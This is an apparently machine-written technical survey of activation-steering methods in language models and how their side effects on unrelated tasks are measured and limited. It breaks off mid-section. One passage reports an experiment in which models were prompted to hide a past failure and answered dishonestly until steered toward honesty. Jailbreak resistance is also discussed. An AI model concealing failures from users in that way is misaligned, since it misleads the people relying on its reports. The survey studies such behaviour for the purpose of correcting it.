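# Activation steering methods that limit side effects on unrelated inputs

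## What steering changes and how side effects are measured

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal activations, the numbers it computes to get from a prompt to its next word, usually without changing its trained weights. A developer who wants a chat model to flatter its users less can look for a direction in those activations that is associated with flattery, and subtract it while the model writes. Finding the direction takes minutes on one graphics processor, and the developer can turn the intervention up, down or off for each request. But the same subtraction also acts on the activations when a user asks for a proof or a recipe. The intended change is the target effect, and any other change is a side effect. The easiest side effect to measure is capability loss, a drop in score on unrelated tasks such as mathematics or knowledge questions.

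### Adding a vector to the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one long vector for each token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from the stream, computing something and adding the result back. The layers communicate only through this stream, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it. A vector that an experimenter adds halfway up the stack behaves the same way, so the later layers read it along with everything else.

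Additive steering fits on one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream for a token at some chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength.

The standard recipe for v is contrastive activation addition (CAA), from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They took multiple-choice questions about a behaviour and made two prompts from each, identical except for the answer letter at the end. One letter matched the behaviour and the other its opposite. They recorded the activations at that letter and averaged the differences over all N questions:

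v = (1/N) Σ [h(question, answer showing the behaviour) − h(question, answer not showing it)]

An earlier method, Activation Addition, used a single pair of prompts. CAA averages over hundreds of pairs, which cancels much of what is peculiar to any one question. While the model generates its reply, CAA adds αv at every token after the user's prompt. On Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the corrigibility vector with α = 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer, the one that accepts human correction, from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector had little useful effect at the same strength, moving the corresponding probability from 0.63 to 0.60. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, from November 2026, still builds its own vectors by the same difference of means.

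The added vector αv is the same for every input, so a token in a Python function gets the same push as a token in a fawning reply. Later layers cannot isolate v and ignore it when the behaviour is irrelevant, because models seem to represent more concepts than the residual stream has dimensions. The directions for different concepts therefore cannot all be perpendicular, and a push along one is also a small push along many others. The average difference can also pick up other differences between the two sets of examples, such as tone or length.

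Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a common tool for separating overlapping directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained a network with one wide hidden layer to rebuild a model's activations. For an activation x, the encoder computes c = ReLU(Mx + b), where ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The decoder returns Mᵀc, the sum of the rows of M, each weighted by its entry in c. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the entries of c, so most entries are zero and each activation is rebuilt from a few of the many directions. An SAE feature is one of those directions, and its entry in c measures how active it is. One feature responded mostly to apostrophes, and deleting it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as in "let's". Other features are harder to interpret.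 Researchers no longer need to train their own SAEs, since McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released them for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### Why damage grows with strength

*Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) attributes side effects to steering producing hidden states that did not occur in training. It found that vectors strong enough to make Llama-2-chat-7B safer could lower its score by about one point on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions with answers graded by GPT-4. The paper estimates that this drop is roughly equivalent to halving pretraining compute. *Why Steering Works* (2026) offers a geometric version of the explanation, in which ordinary activations lie on or near a thin curved surface and a straight push moves them off it, to places where the remaining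 layers decode unreliably. The paper assumes this rather than proving it. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that the push often needs to be large, with a steering vector about as long as the activation itself or longer.

There is also some mathematics. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified transformer that has learned its training data perfectly, steered with a difference-of-means vector. They tracked cross-entropy, the model's average surprise at the true next token. For small α the increase is approximately

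ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ V α²

where V measures how unevenly the vector shifts the scores of the tokens that the model might have predicted. There is no term in plain α because the unsteered model already sits at the bottom of the cross-entropy curve, and a small step away from the bottom of a curve costs almost nothing. Doubling the strength then quadruples the cost. V is zero only if the vector shifts all those tokens equally, in which case it does not steer. The scores themselves move in proportion to α, so a weak dose buys its effect cheaply and each further increment costs more than the last.

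At the other extreme, when αv is much larger than h, the prompt stops affecting the output. Transformers rescale the residual stream before predicting the next token, so only the direction of v still matters. At α = 200, models steered towards joy put words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among their most likely next tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text for eleven language models. As predicted, it followed a U shape around zero strength and flattened out at large strengths. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes the practical consequence, which is that past a certain strength the steering effect levels off while perplexity and repetition get sharply worse.

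All this concerns an average over large amounts of text. On a particular benchmark a steered model can come out slightly ahead.

### Putting numbers on side effects

The most direct measure compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. If P is the steered distribution and Q the unsteered one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

with the sum running over all tokens x. Suppose an unsteered model gives three candidate tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and steering changes them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then

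D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.1682 + 0.1216 + 0.1386 = 0.092

Identical distributions give zero. Swapping P and Q gives 0.085 here, so the order matters. The most likely token is the same before and after steering, so a test that checks only the model's top answer would detect no change.

Real measurements also show that KL divergence picks up changes well before benchmarks do. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) steered a 1.5-billion-parameter model to study how models come to answer from the text in front of them. At strengths 10, 20, 30 and 40, the KL divergence was 0.019, 0.076, 0.170 and 0.303. It grew with the square of the strength to within 0.001 (four, nine and sixteen times 0.019 are 0.076, 0.171 and 0.304). Yet at strength 20, scores on two benchmarks of 1,000 questions each moved only from 0.423 to 0.400 and from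 0.754 to 0.752, both within noise. Whether changes that small matter depends on what the model is for.

Those two benchmarks were MMLU and ARC, which recur throughout work on steering, along with a handful of other measures:

- Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens.
- For judged fluency, a second language model grades the steered text. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, use a scale from 0 (not fluent) to 2 (at most minor issues).
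- MMLU tests knowledge. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced it with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many from practice papers for real examinations.
- GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems in words, which take several steps to solve.
- ARC asks multiple-choice questions from school science, and HellaSwag asks which of several endings best continues a short everyday passage.

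A steering method that doesn't change scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU may still impair the reasoning that GSM8K tests. A multiple-choice answer can depend on a single prediction, but a worked GSM8K solution runs to dozens or hundreds of tokens. The intervention acts on each token, and one mistake can make the final answer wrong.

The scoring rule also affects how large a side effect appears. Panickssery and colleagues concluded that CAA does not significantly affect MLMU performance, because scores under steering stayed between 0.57 and 0.65, compared with 0.63 without steering. But they cut the questions down to two options and reported the average probability of the right one, so random guessing scores 0.50. A fall from 0.63 to 0.57 therefore removes nearly half of the model's margin over random guessing. With 570 questions, some of the fall may be noise, but it is still generous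 to call the effect "minimal".

### Comparing methods at matched effect

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) separates efficacy (whether the target property changes) from specificity (whether only the target property changes). A method can score well on specificity simply because it has little efficacy. In the extreme case, a method with α set to zero has no side effects because it does no steering. Comparing methods at a single setting introduces less obvious versions of the same problem.

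In a hypothetical comparison of two steering methods, A and B, the target effect is the rise, in percentage points, in the share of replies that show the desired behaviour, and the loss is the drop in points on a knowledge test. For both methods, the effect grows in proportion to steering strength, and the loss grows with the square of the strength.

| Strength α | A: target effect | A: loss | B: target effect | B: loss |
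|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 30 | 3 |
| 8 | 20 | 4 | 60 | 12 |
| 12 | 30 | 9 | 90 | 27 |

In every row, A does a third of the damage that B does, so a paper that fixed α = 4 for both would recommend A. But the ranking reverses when the two methods are compared at the same effect. To get an effect of 30 points, A needs strength 12 and loses 9 points, while B needs strength 4 and loses 3. Comparing methods at equal α is meaningless because α multiplies vectors of different lengths, which different methods may add at different layers or to different numbers of tokens.

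The comparison can also be reversed by fixing a capability budget (a ceiling on the loss) and measuring which method steers most within it. It is better still to plot the whole curve of effect against loss, as Yang and colleagues do in their SteerScope suite.

The target effect is usually an average over inputs. A vector with a good average can still do nothing on some inputs or push them the wrong way, as Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on CAA. Braun found steering more reliable when the individual activation differences averaged to form the vector point in similar directions.

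Aggregate scores can hide the fact that steering is changing the wrong outputs. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, presented at a 2025 workshop on small-scale machine learning research, Raedler, Li and colleagues compared steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. In the pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In the fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype, which the aggregate scores concealed. This might happen if a test offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an irrelevant completion and combines all three into one score. A vector that only makes the irrelevant completion less likely can then improve the score without changing the balance between the other two. Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning confines a model's activations to fewer directions, which entangles unrelated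 behaviours and makes steering less precise. Even if that explanation is wrong, the finding is a concern because the models people actually use are fine-tuned.

### Where the damage comes from

Researchers agree that steering too hard breaks a model. They disagree about why moderate steering does harm, and the remedy depends on the answer.

Side effects may come from a poorly chosen steering vector. A mean difference includes everything that differed between the sets of examples, and a vector chosen for its measured effects might exclude the unrelated differences. But *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) finds that different behaviours share subspaces inside the model, so even a vector that isolates one behaviour could disturb another.

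The fault may instead lie in the objective. The CAA formula uses examples of the behaviour and its opposite, but no neutral prompts, which are ordinary inputs on which a steered model should behave like the unsteered one. Because nothing in the procedure discourages changes in the model's behaviour on neutral prompts, adding an explicit penalty for those changes might be enough to limit side effects.

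A more geometric explanation is that the model is sensitive to changes in only a few directions, so one should remove or shrink the components of v along them. The context-grounding measurements offer limited evidence on this. At strength 40, the steering vector produced a divergence of 0.303, compared with 0.181 for a matched random vector. Direction therefore matters, but by less than a factor of two in this case, and much of the disturbance seems to result from adding any vector of that size.

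Intervening at inference may also be a mistake in itself, because the model's weights have not adapted to the intervention. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes methods that update the weights as usually more robust, and notes that many of them include explicit terms to preserve other behaviour. These methods need far more compute and full access to the model.

Sceptics doubt that any of these repairs removes the trade-off. In SteerScope, every activation steering method that steered harder than a prompting baseline also had larger side effects, and the cross-entropy result implies that any vector that steers does some harm. But that result applies only to a fixed vector added to every input of a model with fixed weights, so it doesn't cover methods that steer only some inputs or retrain the model. It also puts no lower limit on V, so the unavoidable harm could be too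 small to matter.

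## Choosing vectors by their effects on sparse-autoencoder features

A developer can build a contrastive vector without steering the model, so nobody knows its side effects until someone uses it. On one view, building vectors this way causes the side effects, and the remedy is to measure the effects of steering before choosing a vector.

Adding the direction of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature can have effects that the feature's label does not suggest, even though each feature supposedly stands for one thing. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, describe a feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, that is active on the name of a month when it follows a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with that feature makes the model write the digits of years. They chose this example for its clarity, but the problem is common.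 *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that steering a model that writes radiology reports with SAE features caused more off-target than on-target changes, and no observable change in about 35% of cases.

### SAE-Targeted Steering

Chalnev and colleagues called their remedy SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS). To measure a single vector, they add it to the residual stream at layer 12 and have the model write many short continuations of a prompt. They feed the finished text back through the model as far as layer 12, encode the activations there with an SAE of 16,384 features, and average over all tokens. Subtracting the same average for unsteered text gives the vector's effects:

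y = E_steered[f(h)] − E_unsteered[f(h)]

Here f(h) lists the feature activations for one token and E is the average. The SAE thus measures what the model wrote under steering, not how the added vector disturbed later layers.

They repeated this for 50,000 vectors, all of them feature directions from a larger SAE at the same layer. Some directions are far more potent than others, so they set each vector's strength separately, at the point where the model's cross-entropy had risen by 0.5. That is a fairly heavy dose, since it multiplies perplexity by about 1.65. Then they fitted a linear map from vectors to effects:

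ŷ = vM + b

The steering vector v has length 1. M has a row for each dimension of the residual stream and a column for each feature (it is not the SAE's own weight matrix). The last term, b, is the change that the map predicts whatever the vector. To target feature j, they take

v = M_j/‖M_j‖ − λ Mb/‖Mb‖

with λ = 1, and rescale the result to length 1. M_j is the column for feature j, and ‖·‖ means length. The first term is the direction with the largest predicted effect on feature j. The second term subtracts a direction associated with b, that is, with the features that move whenever anyone steers with anything. Most of those are active on a large share of all text.

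As a toy example, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the SAE has three features, for weddings, churches and filler words. Their columns in M are (3, 4), (4, 2) and (1, 0), and b = (0, 0, 2), so steering with any vector adds 2 to the filler feature. The wedding column has length 5, so the first term is (0.6, 0.8). Mb is (2, 0), so the second term is (1, 0). The difference is (−0.4, 0.8). The wedding feature's own SAE direction is (0.96, 0.28). In the table, each candidate is scaled to give a predicted rise of 5 in the wedding feature, so only the side effects differ.

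| Candidate | Vector added | Weddings | Churches | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's own SAE direction | (1.2, 0.35) | 5 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| First term only | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Full formula | (−1, 2) | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The SAE direction raises the church feature more than the wedding feature, while the full formula leaves the church feature unchanged. No term in the formula refers to churches. The effect on them cancels because the church column happens to point in a similar direction to the filler column, and it would not cancel with other numbers.

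The obvious way to raise one feature and little else, which is the method's stated aim, is to use the pseudoinverse of M to solve for the vector whose predicted effects come closest to raising feature j and leaving every other feature unchanged. Chalnev and colleagues tried this, and it steered much worse, with an average score of 0.12 against 0.36 on the evaluation below. They attribute this to the calibration of strength, which already penalises directions that disturb many features. Such a direction reaches the 0.5 limit on cross-entropy at a low strength, so its measured effect on any one feature is small. After rescaling to length 1, M_j therefore already favours directions that raise feature j without disturbing many others. If they are right, most of the protection against side effects comes from how they collected the data rather than from how they compute the vector from M.

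### How well it steers

The SAE-TS paper tested the method on nine targets, including anger, weddings, London and the French language. For each setting, the model generated 256 continuations of "I think", each 32 tokens long, with the vector added at every token. GPT-4o-mini rated each text from 1 to 10 on how well it matched the target and, separately, on how coherent and grammatical it was. The paper rescaled both average ratings to run from 0 to 1, multiplied them, and reported the product at each method's best strength. This is fairer than comparing methods at equal strength, though it does not hold the target effect fixed.

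On Gemma-2-2B, SAE-TS averaged 0.360, contrastive vectors 0.217 and raw SAE directions 0.129. SAE-TS scored highest on seven targets and roughly tied on an eighth. A good part of its lead comes from the London target, where it scored 0.538, contrastive vectors 0.048 and raw SAE directions 0.006, because neither of the other methods could get the model to mention the city at any strength. On the 9-billion-parameter version, the averages were closer, at 0.338, 0.253 and 0.218 in the same order, and contrastive vectors scored highest on four of the nine targets.

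Raw SAE directions may also work better than these results suggest. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled data to choose the features, and their performance on a standard steering benchmark came close to that of a light form of fine-tuning.

At low strengths, SAE-TS raised the coherence score from the unsteered model's 0.64 to about 0.71. The second term of the formula had this effect by itself, and at higher strength it also put a proper noun into almost every continuation. Chalnev and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini gave higher scores to text containing names. The increase is about a tenth, so it can explain only a little of SAE-TS's 66% lead over contrastive vectors.

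A more serious worry is that the map is a linear approximation of a nonlinear model. Every training vector has length 1, so the map contains no information about how effects change with strength. It predicts that a stronger vector will produce the same mixture of features in larger amounts. For London, the best strength was 100. At 160 the mixture changed, and the model wrote almost exclusively about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. A developer therefore still has to try several strengths and read the output.

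### Starting from examples

SAE-TS can only target features that the SAE contains. The SAE for the 9-billion-parameter model had no feature specific to London, so Chalnev and colleagues had to combine features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. Feature Guided Activation Additions (FGAA) builds such combinations automatically (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*).

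FGAA starts from examples with and without the behaviour, as contrastive activation addition does. It encodes both sets with the SAE, averages the feature activations in each, and subtracts. It then discards features active on more than 1% of tokens, along with features that respond most to the start-of-text marker, and keeps only the few with the largest differences. That leaves a list t of desired feature changes. FGAA puts t through the linear map that Chalnev and colleagues had already fitted:

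v = Mt/‖Mt‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

With a single feature in t, this is SAE-TS again.

It matters that FGAA encodes before it subtracts, because running an ordinary contrastive vector through the SAE can give a nearly meaningless list of features. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed this in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They encoded a corrigibility vector for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and a vector of zeros. The most active feature was the same for both, with an activation of 95.04 for the corrigibility vector and 89.06 for the zeros. The second most active feature also matched, at 36.34 and 35.94.

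The cause is the constant that an SAE's encoder adds for each feature, which is 86.20 for the top feature in this case. These constants cancel components that all activations share, whatever the text. Subtracting one activation from another removes the shared components, but the encoder still adds its constants, even though there is nothing left for them to cancel. Lengthening the steering vector does not restore the shared components.

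Mayne and colleagues also found that SAEs misrepresent features that a steering vector should suppress. Of the features active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts showing the opposite behaviour. A steering vector should suppress those features, but an SAE cannot output negative activations, so it outputs zero. Suppressing one feature can also make the SAE activate another. In one case, the vector suppressed a feature that points nearly opposite to a second feature (cosine similarity −0.82), so the SAE activated the second, even though that feature was hardly ever active on either kind of prompt.

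SAE-TS avoids both problems because it only encodes activations from real text. FGAA follows the order that Mayne and colleagues recommended, which requires two encodings and so introduces reconstruction error twice. Its differences can be negative, but Soo and colleagues found that including the negative features made steering worse, so they dropped them. They reason that the opposite of a concept is a scattered collection. For praise, the negative features included crime, sarcasm and fatigue, and suppressing all of these removes language that the model may need. That argument fits the topics and moods they tested, but corrigibility has a much narrower opposite, so negative features may be worth keeping there.

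Soo and colleagues used the nine targets and the scoring rule from the SAE-TS evaluation, with 100 continuations per setting:

| Method | Mean score, 2B | Targets won, 2B | Mean score, 9B | Targets won, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive vectors | 0.220 | 0 | 0.273 | 3 |
| Raw SAE directions | 0.140 | 0 | 0.227 | 1 |
| SAE-TS | 0.365 | 1 | 0.347 | 1 |
| FGAA | 0.470 | 8 | 0.398 | 4 |

FGAA's lead over SAE-TS is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. Soo and colleagues chose FGAA's number of features for each target by trying every value from one to eight on that same target, an advantage SAE-TS did not have. For anger on the larger model, the best number was one, so the two methods produced the same vector. It scored 0.236 as SAE-TS and 0.212 as FGAA, which gives an idea of the noise in the scores. The two methods' vectors are also similar throughout, with an average cosine similarity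 of 0.89 on the smaller model and 0.93 on the larger. Most of the difference between FGAA and contrastive vectors (cosine similarity 0.23 and 0.26) seems to come from the fitted map that FGAA shares with SAE-TS.

### Filtering with the SAE alone

Fitting the map takes 50,000 rounds of steering for each layer, and Soo and colleagues worked at layer 12 because public maps existed only for that layer. Other methods skip the measurement and use the SAE as a filter. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) encode each example, keep the k features whose average activation differs most between the two sets, and set the rest to zero. They then decode the result, add back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and compute a difference of means as usual. They assume that the discarded features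 are noise from the particular examples.

They tested six behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, with 50 prompts each. The success rate was the share of prompts on which steering added the desired behaviour. With the best k for each behaviour, denoising raised the success rate of the plain difference of means on five of the six, for instance from 16% to 26% on sycophancy. But each prompt changes the rate by two percentage points, and picking the best of four values of k inflates the results. With k fixed, the average over the six behaviours is between 19.0% and 23.3%, depending on k, compared with 19.7% without denoising. In a separate test they put the discarded features back in growing amounts, and the success rate generally fell. This supports the idea that those features interfere with steering, but it does not show that removing them reduces side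 effects.

A feature that differs strongly between the two sets may be unrelated to the behaviour. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) therefore removes features according to their meaning instead of relying only on activation statistics.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, builds a steering vector one SAE feature at a time. The method records how often each feature is active in each dataset, then adds features to move these frequencies towards those of the target text. To limit side effects, it estimates how far each new feature would push the model from a reference body of text and excludes any feature that exceeds a fixed limit. This limit applies to each feature separately, so the finished vector can still push the model further from the reference text than any single feature would.

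The task was to make a model ask a particular kind of question about a topic, such as one about causes or alternatives. Morise compared methods at the best steering strength that kept a fluency and format score above a threshold. On Gemma-2-9B, steering at layer 31 produced the right kind of question 95% of the time on average, compared with 88% for denoised vectors. At layer 20 the two methods were nearly equal, at about 86%. The reference text in the main experiment was a pool of generated questions rather than general prose, so this was a weak test of whether the budget protects ordinary language.

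### What happened to capability

Coherence, fluency and success rate are weak evidence of capability, because a model can write 32 grammatical tokens about London and still be unable to add. Of the four methods, only FGAA has reported results on capability benchmarks, and only for the smaller model. Chalnev and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Morise do not show whether their vectors preserve knowledge or reasoning.

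Soo and colleagues measured perplexity on 100 web documents. They also ran the first five questions from each MMLU subject and the first ten from each category of MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten answer options. For these benchmarks, they used the vectors for anger, Christianity and conspiracy theories. Every vector had length 1, so the strengths are comparable across methods. Perplexity began to climb at a strength of about 40 for all four methods, although raw SAE directions did some damage below that. Scores on both benchmarks stayed close to normal below 50, fell steeply between 50 and 150, and ended near zero. Random guessing on MMLU would score 25%, so by then the models had presumably stopped giving usable answers.

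These thresholds are a problem for the whole approach because the most effective steering strengths lie in the range where capability falls steeply. The best strength for the "love" vector on this model was 80, and Chalnev and colleagues had found 100 best for London. Soo and colleagues conclude that the trade-off applies regardless of method. FGAA might still do less damage for the same effect, since its scores are higher, but they did not plot capability against effect. At low strength, the other three methods slightly improved MMLU-Pro while FGAA left it flat, which they take as a sign of precision. With ten questions per category, the difference could easily be chance.

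### Forecasting side effects before steering

Measuring effects is expensive, and several groups have tried to predict them instead. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, starts from the observation that a small push changes later features roughly in proportion to its size. If u_j is the activation of feature j at a later layer and d is the direction added, then

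Δu_j ≈ α ∇u_j · d

where the gradient ∇u_j gives the direction in which feature j is most sensitive. Side effects should be wide when d overlaps with the sensitive directions of many features. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models, counted how many later features moved, and tried to predict the counts from properties that need no steering, such as how many other SAE directions lie close to d. The rank correlation between prediction and outcome (1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for none) was 0.63 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.56 on GPT-2-small, but only 0.38 on Gemma-2-2B.

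The predictions help to choose features. On Llama, features that Duan's model had rated clean changed 0.209 later features per unit of effect on the output, compared with 0.281 for those rated messy. However, the best predictor differed between models, and on GPT-2-small the clean features' advantage in side effects faded when Duan doubled the steering strength, as expected if the linear approximation becomes less accurate at higher strengths.

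Avoiding crowded directions can also require stronger steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that steering with a feature that has many close neighbours also activates those neighbours. If they contribute to the same behaviour, the crowded feature reaches the target effect at a lower strength than an isolated one.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measure behaviours directly instead of using sparse-autoencoder features. They list 67 behaviours, from concision and empathy to refusing harmful requests, and build a cross-effect matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j. They used standard difference-of-means vectors on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of these vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted.

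For each vector, they sampled four replies to each of 96 prompts at each of five strengths, for a total of about 128,000 replies per model. A larger model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Each matrix entry is the slope of a behaviour's score against steering strength, averaged over prompts. To keep the text from degenerating, they used only strengths that raised perplexity by at most 20%, so the matrix describes moderate steering.

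Even there, between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions moved scores by about 0.007. Many of these side effects are versions of the same shift between elaborate and terse answers, an axis that contains about 64% of the variance. Removing that axis still leaves roughly half of the significant effects largely unchanged. Differences in reply length account for at most 19% of the measured effects.

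The matrix is also asymmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Where both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. This undermines the common safety check of assuming that two steering vectors with low cosine similarity interfere little with each other. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot correctly predict both effects in such a pair. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, or 23% after the best of several corrections. Similarity to the refusal direction did not predict the effect on refusal.

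The forecast of Ong and colleagues uses only unsteered text, between 1,288 and 2,039 replies per model. From these they fit a linear map W that predicts activations four to five layers above the steering layer, and for each behaviour j a linear probe r_j that predicts its score from those later activations. The forecast effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

(W v_i) · r_j

The map takes the steering vector v_i to a higher layer, where the probe measures how much of behaviour j it contains. Swapping the two behaviours changes the result, as it should, because behaviour i enters as a vector and behaviour j as a probe. The method resembles the SAE-TS map, but uses behaviours instead of features and ordinary text instead of 50,000 rounds of steering.

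For a held-out steering vector, the rank correlation between forecast and measured side effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine similarity. Those figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours with reliable probes, and over all 67 they drop to between 0.22 and 0.30. Repeating the measurement would give 0.83 to 0.91, so the forecasts still miss most of the predictable structure, mainly because of poor probes. Curvature seems a minor problem at these strengths, since allowing the score to vary nonlinearly with strength improved the fit only slightly.

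Among the tenth of side effects that it forecasts to be largest, the method gets the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Raw cosine similarity gets 66% to 75% right, and the difference between it and the method is within statistical error on each model. The size of a side effect depends mostly on which behaviour is affected. How easily each behaviour moves in general is a better predictor of the largest side effects than the forecast, but calculating it requires the measured matrix. Flagging a tenth of the candidates catches only 18% to 23% of the largest effects, so a developer can use the forecast to decide what to check first, but not to rule out side effects without checking them.

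## Steering only flagged inputs and penalising changes on the rest

Forecasting side effects can help a developer pick a better steering vector, but the vector still acts on every input. Developers usually build these vectors without neutral prompts. If that omission causes the side effects, a developer can explicitly preserve the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, either by switching steering off for them or by penalising any change to that behaviour.

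### Gates

Conditional activation steering adds the steering vector only when a classifier flags a prompt as needing it. Every other prompt goes through the unmodified model, so steering has no side effects on those prompts. Stickland and colleagues tried two classifiers on Llama-2-chat-7B, which they were steering to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). One was a logistic probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations at layer 20 and adds almost no overhead. The other was Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model that roughly doubled the number of parameters in memory.

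Without a gate, steering at strength 0.5 lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.53 to 6.05. Gating with the probe gave a score of 6.43, and gating with Llama Guard 2 kept it at 6.53. The score was lower with the probe because it flagged 20% of the harmless MT-Bench requests, while Llama Guard 2 flagged none.

Missed attacks also weakened the defence. On a version of the model trained to tolerate steering, the vector cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 20.4% to 17.7% when applied to every prompt, but only to 19.6% when applied just to those the probe flagged. The probe flagged 67% of the prompts in this test, so if steering helped equally on all prompts, the gate would have kept about two-thirds of the benefit. It kept less than a third. Perhaps the jailbreaks that succeed against the model also tend to evade the probe, although differences this small could partly be chance.

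Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, made the decision separately for each token. Their system prompts gave Llama-3.3-70B a role and a past failure to hide, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and a user then asked about it. A judge model scored the honesty of each reply from 0 to 100. To build the gate, they fitted a logistic regression to the activations of honest and dishonest replies, which gave them a direction v̂ of length 1 and a decision boundary m. A token's position along the direction is ρ = h · v̂. If ρ is at or above m, they leave the token alone. Otherwise they apply one of two corrections:

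- Target gate: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂
- Mirror gate: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

The target gate moves every flagged token to the same point s, well inside the honest range. The mirror gate, at α = 1, reflects the token across the boundary m. If m = 0 and s = 10, the target gate moves a token at −8 by 18, and the mirror gate moves it by 16. For a token at −0.5, just on the wrong side of the boundary, the moves are 10.5 and 1.

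They ran the same comparison with prompts that made the model dismissive of distressed users, steering it towards compassion.

| Method | Honesty | MMLU, honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU, compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Uniform steering | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target gate | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror gate | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

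The mirror gate did the least damage but also steered the least, so the table does not compare methods at equal steering effect. The effects were closer on MASK, a benchmark of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. With the same vector and settings, uniform steering raised the MASK honesty score from 53.6% to 77.1%, and the mirror gate raised it to 75.5%. Uniform steering lowered the MMLU score by about 13 points, while the mirror gate lowered it by about 3. This is fairly good evidence that the gate does more than weaken the steering.

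The target gate, on the other hand, did more damage than uniform steering when the goal was honesty. Herbster and colleagues traced this to false positives. On Llama, tokens from ordinary test questions fall near or below the honesty boundary, and the target gate pushes each of them all the way to s. On Qwen3.6-27B, the target gate preserved capability. The boundary was placed without using neutral text, so ordinary tokens could fall on either side by chance. The mirror gate shares the boundary, but its errors do less damage because it moves borderline tokens only slightly. Its open-ended replies still won only about 42% of comparisons against the unsteered model, where 50% would mean no loss. Uniform steering won about 9%. Null-space maps, the subject of the next section, act like gates that take neutral text into account.

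### KL-then-steer

A gate offers no protection on the inputs it flags, including those it flags by mistake. In June 2024, Stickland and colleagues proposed KL-then-steer (KTS) to make steering harmless on benign prompts. It trains the model and not the vector. The loss is

L(θ) = E[ D( P_θ,v(· | x) ‖ P₀(· | x) ) ]

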